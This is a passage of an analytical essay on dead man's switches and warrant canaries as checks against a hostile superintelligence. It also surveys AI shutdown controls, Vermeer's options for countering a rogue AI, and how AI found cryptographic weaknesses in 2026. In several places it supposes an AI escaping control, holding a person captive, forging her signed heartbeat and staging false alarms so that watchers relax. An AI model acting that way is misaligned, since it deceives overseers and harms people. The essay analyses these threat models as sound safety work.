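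If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. This is a dead man's switch applied to the AI, which stops working unless it keeps receiving permission. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training jobs also stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

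These are sensible controls for a company's own computers, where every request passes through the company's software. Duarte's colleague could not use them against an AI that already ran a country's power grid and factories, because its actions would not have to pass through OpenAI's software. A proposed US law has a similar limit. CPO Magazine reports that a developer could face fines of up to $20 million a day for failing to shut down a rogue AI when required to. The fines would give companies a strong reason to build a working switch, but they would not help a developer who had lost the ability to use it.

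*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and quickly once an AI had spread around the world. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer considers better when the target is known.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then the result would be uncertain, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and a windowless metal one cuts it tenfold. The attack could also cripple the power and communications people would need to keep fighting, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

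Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard. It has few central points of failure, and physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. The United States might find it easier to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its top-level servers are American. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But people need those names far more than an AI does, since a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would have to remove it without the internet to coordinate. It would also disrupt a survival check by stopping every other holder's heartbeat at the same moment.

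Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing resources that the rogue AI needs or to hunt it down. These programs are speculative and might also get out of control. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably and that governments should plan together before a crisis. Above all, Vermeer emphasizes preventing such an AI from emerging.

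Leaders would also want to know who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker was a key need because the international response depended on it. A missing heartbeat would not identify the cause, which could be an AI, a foreign government, a medical emergency or a storm.

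### False triggers and missed ones

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Duarte is captive in 100 of every 100,000 months. The AI keeps her heartbeat going in 80 of those months, and the heartbeat stops in the other 20. It also stops in about 1,000 of the months in which she is free, because of illness or a bad connection. Only about 2 per cent of missing heartbeats would then occur while she was captive.

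Whether the colleague should act depends on what the action costs. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, q the chance that the response works, M the harm it would prevent, and F the cost of the response, which people pay whether or not the alarm is real. Acting is worthwhile if

p × q × M > F

With p at 2 per cent, M has to be about 50 times F if the response always works, and about 500 times F if it works only one time in ten. Even to prevent the deaths of all eight billion people, a response that unreliable would be worth trying only if it killed fewer than about 16 million. A series of nuclear explosions that risked retaliation might well kill more than that.

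Modest responses easily pass the same test. The colleague should phone Duarte's neighbours after one missed heartbeat, and should probably get on a plane after two. MI6 took a similarly modest step in 1942 when it broke off contact with van der Reyden over a missing security check.

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its own alerts. SecurityWeek reports that if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false, they must pause the activity. Staff will therefore pause for many false alarms to miss fewer real ones, which is reasonable because they can restart a paused job the next day. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent of the computing power it watches over.

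Nobody can undo the release or deletion of a secret. If Duarte spent two months in a coma, a delete switch could destroy the only key to her life's work, and a release switch could publish documents that endangered her colleagues. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, posed a far worse version of this problem. By most accounts, its crew could launch a retaliatory strike only if leaders had activated the system in advance, contact with those leaders had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Requiring several independent signals makes a false trigger much less likely, but it also lets an adversary prevent a real one by blocking any one of them.

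An AI that ran the network could also cause false alarms on purpose. It could delay Duarte's heartbeat every few months, let the colleague make an expensive journey only to find her at home and well, and wait for the colleague to relax the rule.

The invented figures assume that Duarte's heartbeat is more likely to stop if she is captive than if she is free. The opposite could be true if the AI had her key, because it could send a signed note every Monday, while a free Duarte might forget, fall ill or go on holiday. A missed Monday would then be slight evidence that she was still free.

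## What warrant canaries have shown in practice

Premise 5 requires someone to notice a missing or altered signal and act on it. The best public evidence on how well this works comes from warrant canaries, which companies have published since 2006. Other public signals work similarly, such as bounties that nobody can claim without revealing that some cryptography is broken, but canaries have disappeared often enough to show how readers react. Canaries have also had favourable conditions, because most of their publishers live in countries with working courts and a popular service has many users who might spot a change, whereas Duarte has only one colleague who might do so.

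### Silence and false statements

In the United States, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer records from a phone or internet company without a judge's approval. The letter covers names, billing records and who contacted whom, but not the content of their communications. A senior FBI official can add a gag order by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can cover content as well, and they generally require secrecy.

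*Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler, 2014) cites a White House figure of about sixty national security letters a day. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company, challenged one in court in 2004 and could not publicly identify himself until 2010.

In 2002, Steven Schear proposed the warrant canary on a cryptography mailing list as a way around gag orders. Some public libraries tried the idea the same year. The storage company rsync.net published the first commercial canary in 2006. It signed the statement digitally and included a recent news headline to show that the statement was current.

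The Intercept's *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary* (2015) explains the legal reasoning behind its publisher's canary. A gag order may force a company to keep quiet, but it is much harder to argue that the government can force the company to state falsely that it has received no order.

American courts have often protected people from having to speak. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not make children salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not make drivers display the motto "Live Free or Die". Governments can still require some factual statements, such as health warnings. *What is a warrant canary?*, a 2014 guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that courts have tended to allow this only when the statement is true. In one case, a court let a state require doctors to tell abortion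 patients about an increased risk of suicidal thoughts, because Planned Parenthood had not shown that the warning was untruthful, misleading or irrelevant. EFF knew of no court that had upheld either a forced lie or a warrant canary.

When the government makes someone express even a true message, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, except in commercial matters. The government must then show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Wexler reasoned that a forced lie should face at least the same test, and that the government might fail it because it could let a canary's publisher report secret orders in broad numerical ranges, as it already let some companies do. The government could reply that even a broad range reveals the change from no orders to at least one.

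Canaries also weaken a common defence of gag orders, that the orders only stop people from repeating what the government has told them. Wexler notes that a company with a canary was already speaking about the subject before any order arrived.

Many lawyers are less hopeful. Moxie Marlinspike, who helped create the messaging app Signal, wrote in 2014 that every lawyer Marlinspike had consulted expected removing a canary to have the same legal consequences as announcing the order. Schneier (2015), in *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries*, doubted that courts would be impressed by the distinction and could easily imagine "a secret warrant that includes a prohibition against triggering the warrant canary". The sceptics have a strong point, because publishers want judges to treat their silence as no statement at all after telling customers exactly how to read it.

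### What the courts have decided

Twitter brought the most important case so far. In April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report on the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including zero where that was true. The FBI replied that some of the report was classified, and Twitter sued in October.

While the case was pending, Congress passed a law that lets recipients of secret orders publish rough totals. Under this law, a company that reports all its orders as a single total can use bands of 100 once a year or bands of 250 twice a year, according to *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, 2024). If it reports by type of order, the bands widen to 500 or 1,000. It must also give a band for every type in the format it chooses, including types it has never received.

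Every band starts at zero. A company that had received one FISA order and no national security letters might therefore have to report "0–499" for both, so readers could not tell which kind it had received.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled against Twitter in March 2023. The judges applied strict scrutiny and, relying largely on classified evidence, found that the government had met that standard. An FBI official had also argued publicly that detailed figures would show the country's adversaries how safe Twitter was for communication, which is much the same thing ordinary customers read a canary to learn.

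Twitter's lawyer had passed a background check but never saw the classified evidence, which the government said he had no need to know. Judge VanDyke, who wrote separately, thought the public evidence was enough to decide the case. EFF called the ruling a new low in judges' deference to national security claims. On 8 January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from the company, by then called X, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*.

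None of this settled whether the government can force a company to maintain a false canary, and the question still appears to be open. The legal site Just Security noted in 2014 that lawyers had expected a company to ask a court whether the government could compel a lie, but Twitter was asking for permission to publish its figures at all.

The ruling weakens one of Wexler's arguments. Wexler thought strict scrutiny might protect companies from forced lies even if gag orders faced an easier test. The appeals court has now applied strict scrutiny to limits on what Twitter could disclose, and the government still won. Strict scrutiny alone therefore seems to offer publishers little protection. A publisher would have to persuade judges that forcing a lie is worse than forcing silence, though many judges might agree.

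Another part of the ruling may help companies that publish canaries. The judges drew on a 1990 Supreme Court case about a grand jury witness to explain why Twitter was not entitled to the special procedures that apply to censorship. The Court had let the witness reveal his own testimony once the grand jury had finished, but left in place a ban on revealing what other witnesses had said. A company that has received no order has learned nothing from the government, so its canary resembles the witness's own testimony. This is a reason to let a company publish an honest canary, but a weaker reason to let it withdraw the canary after an order, because the withdrawal reveals something the company learned from the government.

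### Australia's ban

Australia avoided the problem of forced lies by banning canaries for one type of warrant. A 2015 law required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications, and it created journalist information warrants for agencies that wanted to search those records for a reporter's source. The law made it a crime to disclose "information about the existence or non-existence" of such a warrant, so a publisher may not say that it has received none, even when this is true.

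MEAA (2017), the Australian journalists' union, warned that anyone who reported a warrant's existence could go to prison for two years and that journalists could never challenge one. A 1995 law had used the same wording for warrants to intercept calls. Neither law covers every kind of secret order, so Australia has banned only some canaries.

The ban works because a canary gives a warning only by stopping. If nobody may publish the reassuring statement, every publisher is silent from the start, and readers learn nothing from any one publisher's silence.

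### What happened when canaries disappeared

Riseup, a volunteer group in Seattle that provides email to activists, had one of the few canaries whose meaning became clear. Riseup did not update it in late 2016, and users began to worry. In February 2017 the group explained that it had received two sealed warrants from the FBI, with a gag order that had kept it from updating the canary. The warrants concerned an account connected with ransomware and a criminal group that extorted money by threatening websites.

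The canary had therefore worked, but its readers could not tell how serious the problem was. Some activists feared that the authorities had gained access to everybody's email, although the warrants concerned only two accounts. Riseup later rewrote its canary to remove any mention of gag orders. This will prevent similar scares, but Riseup could now receive another gag order and still publish the same statement.

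The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, was much more explicit. In February 2024 it removed the canary from its website and explained in the site's public change log that it had received an enquiry from a state authority that required confidentiality. It did not name the authority. Although anybody could read the log, the press took about three weeks to report the change.

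Pinterest's canary was the line "National Security: 0", which its quarterly reports included from July 2013. In 2015 the figure became 0–249, and the company began reporting it every six months. A company that has received no secret order has no obvious reason to replace an exact zero with a range, and the new range and timetable match one of the law's options for reporting such orders. EFF said the change strongly implied that Pinterest had received a demand, but did not call it certain. The ranges were meant to obscure small numbers, but they may have made this change easier to interpret than a missing sentence would have been.

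Reddit's canary attracted far more attention. Meyer (2016), in *How Reddit Strongly Hinted It Received a Secret Surveillance Order*, writes that the site's annual transparency report, published that March, omitted the canary. When users asked why, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other". He added, "Even with the canaries, we're treading a fine line."

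Huffman's answer was probably better evidence than the missing statement. If Reddit had left the statement out by mistake, Huffman could have said so and restored it. Duarte's colleague could ask a similar follow-up question after a missed heartbeat, but would need to know that the AI had not written the answer.

Apple seems to have caused a false alarm. In November 2013 it stated that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect phone records in bulk. In September 2014 reporters noticed that the statement was missing from Apple's two latest reports. Wexler thought a change in the reports' format was the likely cause. The phone company Silent Circle dropped its canary in 2016 and described this as a business decision, but outsiders had no good way to check that explanation.

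### Three signatures and an argument

SpiderOak, an online storage company, had one of the most careful designs. From 2014 it published an "All Clear!" message every six months, signed by three people in different places. A government that forced one of them to sign would still need the other two.

In August 2018 SpiderOak posted an update saying that it planned to replace its canary with a transparency report. A post on Reddit claimed that the canary had died, and other sites repeated it. In *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, Schneier (2018) at first thought that the canary had worked, because a company that only wanted a new format would have explained the change. SpiderOak then explained that the canary had changed and not died. Schneier was unconvinced, since any change to a canary is supposed to be a warning. He wrote that SpiderOak had either received a secret demand or misunderstood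 how canaries work, and that no one knows which.

Adam Tervort, who worked for SpiderOak, commented under Schneier's post that the canary had been offline only for the few minutes of a routine update, and that the company had received no national security letter, warrant or subpoena. One reader answered, "I don't believe you!" Another suspected that Tervort might not know, because earlier recipients of national security letters could not tell their own employees. A third noticed that the latest signed message had neither a date nor a news headline. Someone else found it ominous that a SpiderOak software package had recently failed its signature check.

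The three signatures did not help, because nobody disputed that SpiderOak had written the message. People disagreed about why it had written it.

Nothing made public since then shows that an order had arrived, so this was probably a false alarm. One customer in the discussion pointed out that the "All Clear!" messages could be trusted only if the government can't force a company to lie, in which case Tervort's flat denial should have been reassuring too. Many of the people who rejected the denial had relied on that legal principle for years.

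The customer decided to stay with SpiderOak and watch it closely. Others recommended encrypting files before uploading them anywhere. These precautions were easy to take, even without knowing what had happened. The colleague has fewer easy options, because Duarte can't move to another country's AI whenever a message looks strange.

No removal in 2025 or 2026 has become as well known as these. In a more recent dispute, the messaging service Signal stated its position openly instead of relying on a canary. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal* reports that the company said it would not comply with Bill C-22, a proposed Canadian surveillance law. Users can learn from this promise what Signal intends to do, but only later evidence could show whether it had kept its word.

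### Canary Watch

A canary is useful only if somebody checks it, and few customers visit a storage company's legal pages every month. In early 2015, EFF, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, New York University's law school, the Calyx Institute and Harvard's Berkman Center launched Canary Watch, a website that listed canaries and tracked changes to them. At the launch, EFF warned that inattentive readers might never notice a change, and that the meaning of a change was not always obvious.

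The project began with eleven canaries, had fifty within four months and almost seventy after a year, with requests to add dozens more. The coalition then stopped accepting new ones and stopped monitoring those it had. In May 2016, EFF described what the coalition had learned.

Publishers maintained their canaries inconsistently, which caused numerous false alarms. Many did not keep to their own timetables. Some updated their canaries days or weeks late, and others never updated their first statement. Some publishers moved canaries to new web addresses without notice. Some canaries disappeared and came back unchanged, while others disappeared with the whole website. Publishers also made small changes to the wording or grammar, and readers could not tell whether a missing word was a hint or an editor's correction.

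Canaries varied so much that checking them automatically was difficult. Some were plain text, and others were web pages, PDFs or images. One publisher might put its statement in a website banner and another only on GitHub. Some publishers signed their statements cryptographically, and some included the day's weather and top headlines. Some updated them every day, others as rarely as once a year. A program that monitored all of them would need separate rules for almost every publisher, and those rules would have to change whenever a publisher redesigned its site.

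EFF presented the closure as a success, saying that Canary Watch had made canaries better known and had reached a natural end. It also stated that the project, which tracked secret orders, had received no court order or government request to shut down. EFF thought that internet users in general could now do the monitoring, and pointed to how quickly the news about Reddit had spread.

This was too optimistic, because Reddit is among the most visited websites and its users discuss its reports. A small email provider might remove its canary without anyone noticing for months, and even the Ethereum Foundation's removal of its canary went unreported for weeks. The coalition's other findings suggest that monitoring was hard and often inconclusive, and five organisations with legal and technical staff gave it up after about a year.

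A common format would have solved some of these problems. In 2015, First Look Media released AutoCanary, a program to help publishers produce signed statements. The Dutch foundation NLnet later funded a project to standardise canaries and automate their publication and tracking, with a start date of December 2021. According to NLnet's *Canarytail* page, the project did not take place as planned "due to circumstances", and NLnet has kept the page online partly to inspire others to take up the work.

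### How much a missing canary means

Accidental lapses matter for canaries, as they do for Duarte's heartbeat, because most companies rarely receive secret orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 1 per cent chance of receiving a secret order in any reporting period. The company removes its canary 90 per cent of the time when an order arrives, but the canary also lapses by accident in 5 per cent of periods without one.

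Over 10,000 such periods, orders arrive in 100, and the canary disappears in 90 of those. It also disappears in 495 of the 9,900 periods without an order. Of the 585 disappearances, 90, or about 15 per cent, coincide with an order.

The table shows how the answer changes with other invented figures. The last column gives the chance that an order has arrived even though the canary is still there.

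| Chance of an order | Removal after an order | Accidental lapses | Order, if the canary is missing | Order, if the canary is present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 4% | 0.8% |

Cutting accidental lapses from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, roughly what a standard with automatic reminders might have achieved, raises the chance that a missing canary means an order was received from 15 to 65 per cent. That chance is also higher for companies that are more likely to receive an order, so readers were right to take a missing canary more seriously at a huge site like Reddit than at a company with a few hundred customers.

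In the last row, most publishers leave the canary up after receiving an order, perhaps because their lawyers agree with Marlinspike's. A missing canary is then very weak evidence of an order, and one that is still up lowers the chance of an order only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

Nobody has good estimates of these rates for real companies. The publisher usually can't say afterwards whether an order arrived, so outsiders have only a few confirmed cases, such as Riseup's. Duarte's colleague would have even less to go on, because no one has ever observed how often a captive of a superintelligence manages to stop a signal. The colleague could use planned lapses to find out how fast people notice them, but not how Duarte would behave in captivity, so any rule for responding to silence would be based on a guess. London at least had messages from captured operators to study when it ignored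 their missing security checks.

### Canaries for former OpenAI staff

In 2024 a group concerned about AI safety adapted warrant canaries to private contracts. The journalist Kelsey Piper had revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreements also barred them from saying that they had signed. Outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for a lack of complaints, which was especially worrying when that person now worked on AI policy or tested AI models for safety.

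The group proposed "non-disparagement canaries". Former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI would say so publicly, and the group would list their names. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and at first found only five who had publicly reported being released from them.

The publisher of a warrant canary makes a statement in advance and later withdraws it, but here nobody had made such a statement. Instead, some former employees' announcements that they were free were supposed to make the others' silence more noticeable. The legal situation also differed because the argument for warrant canaries depends on limits to the government's power to compel speech, which do not obviously apply to a private contract. A company might be able to pay someone to make a statement, though a court could refuse to enforce a contract that required a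 lie.

Silence was hard to interpret. OpenAI announced that it was dropping its non-disparagement clauses and releasing former employees from them, unless the promise not to criticise had been mutual. One former employee noticed that their release ended the ban on criticism but not the ban on revealing that the agreement existed, so they needed OpenAI's permission to announce the release. OpenAI agreed, but someone else might have stayed silent because they hadn't thought to ask.

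Piper was confident that OpenAI had released most people and that the great majority had not commented. About half a dozen former employees Piper had spoken to before the announcement all later confirmed that they had been released. Others found it strange that people in prominent safety jobs would not clarify this. But former employees had other reasons to stay silent. One said ordinary confidentiality agreements and wanting to stay on good terms with AI companies discouraged criticism more than the clause did.

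Such silence may mean little. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 people signed, OpenAI released 450 of them, and 2 per cent of those released announced it. Of the 491 people who stayed silent, 50 would still be bound, so the chance that a particular silent person is bound would be 10.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before anybody spoke. If 90 per cent of the released people had announced it, the chance would be about 53 per cent. A group of holders who hoped to expose a captive colleague this way would need nearly every free member to speak up every time.

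### Why governments leave canaries alone

An American agency would have little practical difficulty defeating a canary. It could threaten the publisher into signing another statement, or seize the signing key and post the statement itself. Publishers expect it not to do this because a court might object and officials usually obey courts. A government that ignored its courts could force a publisher to lie and to hide the coercion, so readers would see nothing unusual.

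The law distinguishes between forcing someone to stay silent and forcing them to lie, but a kidnapper can ignore that distinction. SpiderOak's three signers lived in different places, which would have made it harder for a government with power in only one of them to coerce all three people. This would not hinder an AI that ran the networks and factories in all three places.

Wexler predicted that companies would eventually build the warning into their products, and called this disclosure by design. Websites already alert users when someone logs in to their account, and a similar alert could appear whenever the police gained access. To prevent the alert, the government would have to interfere with the design before issuing any order. A frightened publisher would no longer decide whether to send the warning, so it should be more likely to go out. But the company must still control its software,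 and the AI in Duarte's country runs the machines that would send the alert.

A superintelligence might respect a rule against forcing people to lie. If its developers managed to train it to obey the law, Duarte could publish a canary with some confidence that the AI would let her stop publishing it. But her colleague would need to know that the AI followed the rule even when no court could enforce it. A colleague who knew that would have little reason to fear that the AI was holding Duarte captive.

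## Quantum computers, AI and the mathematics behind the checks

Premise 6 is that the mathematics holds. If it fails, the AI can compute Duarte's private key from her public key and sign every future reply itself. A fast method of recovering private keys would also work against every other holder who used the same kind of signature.

Most of the signatures people use in 2026 depend on RSA or elliptic curves. An RSA public key contains a number N, which its owner made by multiplying two large primes. Anyone who finds those primes can calculate the private key. In an elliptic-curve system, the owner picks a secret number k and adds a fixed point on a curve to itself k times, using a special rule for adding points. The resulting point is the public key. Computing it from k is quick, but nobody has published a practical way to recover k from the public key on an ordinary computer.

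### What a quantum computer would break

In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to solve both problems. His method looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for example, it can use the remainders left when powers of 2 are divided by 21. These run 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 6, which means that 2⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 21. It also equals (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. The largest factors that 7 and 9 share with 21 are 7 and 3, respectively, which are the prime factors of 21.

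For the numbers in real keys, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the powers at once, then make the unwanted results cancel out to reveal the period. A laptop can do the remaining calculations. A variant of the method finds the k behind an elliptic-curve key. Longer keys help little, because the work grows only modestly with their length.

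The obstacle to breaking RSA with a quantum computer is building the machine. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so prone to error that one reliable qubit may require hundreds of unreliable ones. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million unreliable qubits. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than a million, running for less than a week. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks progress on RSA, still used the 2025 figure in December 2026, and listed 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's method on real hardware. The estimate fell twentyfold in six years through better methods alone, so a forecast based only on how fast people build qubits would give too late a date for breaking RSA.

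Hash functions and ordinary secret keys are much less exposed. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum search method finds one item among N in roughly √N steps, so it needs about 800 steps to search a million possibilities. This halves a key's effective length in bits. Finding a 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, and finding a 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸, which is still out of reach. The steps also have to run one after another, so a hundred quantum computers finish only ten times sooner than one. A memorised passphrase is weakened in the same way, but a longer one makes up for it.

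An ordinary computer needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which would break the binding of a commitment. A quantum computer could in theory find them in about 2⁸⁵ steps, but would need a quantum-readable memory with a similar number of entries.

### Moving to new signatures

Cryptographers have been preparing replacements for years. The US National Security Agency's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes post-quantum cryptography as a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods run on ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and two signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

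ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions and builds on an idea of Lamport's from the 1970s. To prepare to sign one bit, the signer picks two random numbers and publishes the hash of each. Revealing the first number signs a 0, and revealing the second signs a 1. A full signature needs a few hundred such pairs, and each pair can be used for only one message, so SLH-DSA organises an enormous number of one-time keys under a single public key. Its signatures are about 8,000 bytes or more, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme, which is inconvenient for a busy website but does not matter to someone who signs once a month.

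Organisations have been slow to switch. Under the timetable NIST settled in October 2026, RSA and elliptic curves become deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 (*Is RSA broken?*). Systems that handle US national security information have earlier deadlines, the next on 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Duarte would have trouble switching to a post-quantum key. She could sign her new public key with her old key and send it to her colleague, but an AI that had already broken the old key could sign and send a key of its own. The safe way is to hand over the new key in person, but they have not met for two years.

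### What AI found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for another NIST signature standard. HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, improved on the best known attack with about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognise that two differently described lattices are the same. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find one. Two copies of Claude worked on the idea. The first dismissed it as infeasible, but the second later found such a symmetry. The researcher supervising them was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on organising the project.

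The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK, which its designers had offered as a practice target, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so doubling the keys removes much of the reason to use it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) covers the work on HAWK by Léo Ducas, one of its designers.

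Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack does not carry over to ML-DSA or to lattice cryptography in general. It matters for premise 6 because a machine took less than three days to find a weakness that two years of expert review had missed. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), stresses that the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics. It also argues that public-key cryptography is especially exposed, because it needs problems with a neat hidden structure, people have found only a handful of such problems, and too few researchers have studied even the old ones. Ciphers and similar designs are deliberately messy, which leaves an attacker less structure to use.

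The other results from July fit that view. Claude also made an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack works on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and only after the victim has encrypted 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Anthropic reports gains of less than tenfold against SHA-1, a hash function that researchers broke in 2017.

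In September, people used AI to set new records for factoring RSA numbers, which are public challenges. *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September. After Lu's post went viral, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026) examined whether "good old pencil and paper" had been enough. The work had in fact taken thousands of days of graphics-processor (GPU) time. Sixteen days after Lu's announcement, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored RSA-896 with Claude and published both primes in *RSA-896* (2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The run took ten days.

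The table gives figures from *Is RSA broken?*, with estimates for the last two rows.

| Challenge number | Length in bits | Factored | Work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 processor-core years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | no | about 900 GPU-years |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | no | about a trillion GPU-years |

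These records came from faster engineering. The underlying method, the general number field sieve, dates from around 1990. The estimates assume that its running time for a number N grows in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

and ignore practical problems such as memory. On this formula, the 2,048 GPUs used for RSA-896 could factor a 1,024-bit key in a little over five months, while a billion GPUs would need about a thousand years for a 2,048-bit key. Some old systems still use 1,024-bit keys, and they are getting weaker. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents found a cheaper way to factor these keys and another to forge signatures made with them.

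The trillion-year figure also assumes that nobody finds a better method than the number field sieve. On 1 December 2026, *Is RSA broken?* gave the answer "No". The next day, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about new findings that weaken some of the cryptography in use today. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

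One mathematician quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning "quite rare". The NSA did not name the affected systems, but Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, said, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Prince and British officials, who confirmed the discovery and saw no immediate threat.

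On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

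The two companies are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery. This is a reasonable way to protect the public, but it means outsiders can't tell how much work an attack on a 2,048-bit key would now take. It also makes it harder for Duarte to switch to a new key. If her colleague has a message from August that introduces a new key and is signed with her old elliptic-curve key, the colleague would need to know whether anyone could have forged that signature in August. Publishing the dates would not fully settle this, because someone else may have found the weaknesses first.

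### A dent in the replacements

In November, results that Anthropic gave to a group of cryptographers raised concerns about the new standards. They included a quantum attack on module lattices, the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), from the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group, concludes that the attack is far slower against the standards than known attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break their smallest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack does not break the standards.

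These lattices consist of k blocks of size n, and the new attack's running time grows much more slowly with n than experts had expected. The result doesn't apply directly to the standards, partly because they keep n at 256 and gain strength by raising k. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether it will ever work against the real standards. It recommends continuing the transition, choosing the strongest available settings, and combining schemes that depend on different mathematics. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. These are less efficient, but CIRG counts the finding as evidence in their favour.

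Hash-based signatures and the hash-chain login that Lamport described in 1981 avoid the lattice question and the weaknesses that the two companies announced in December. Hash-based signatures give premise 6 the best support of the signature methods available to Duarte, but they would not stop an AI from copying her key while she used it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and P versus NP

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how hard the 3-SAT problem is. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of values for n true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, and cleverer methods reduced the base to about 1.3. The hypothesis held that no method could do better than cⁿ for some fixed c greater than 1. OpenAI's result shows that 3-SAT can be solved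 in time that still grows very fast, but eventually more slowly than cⁿ for any such c.

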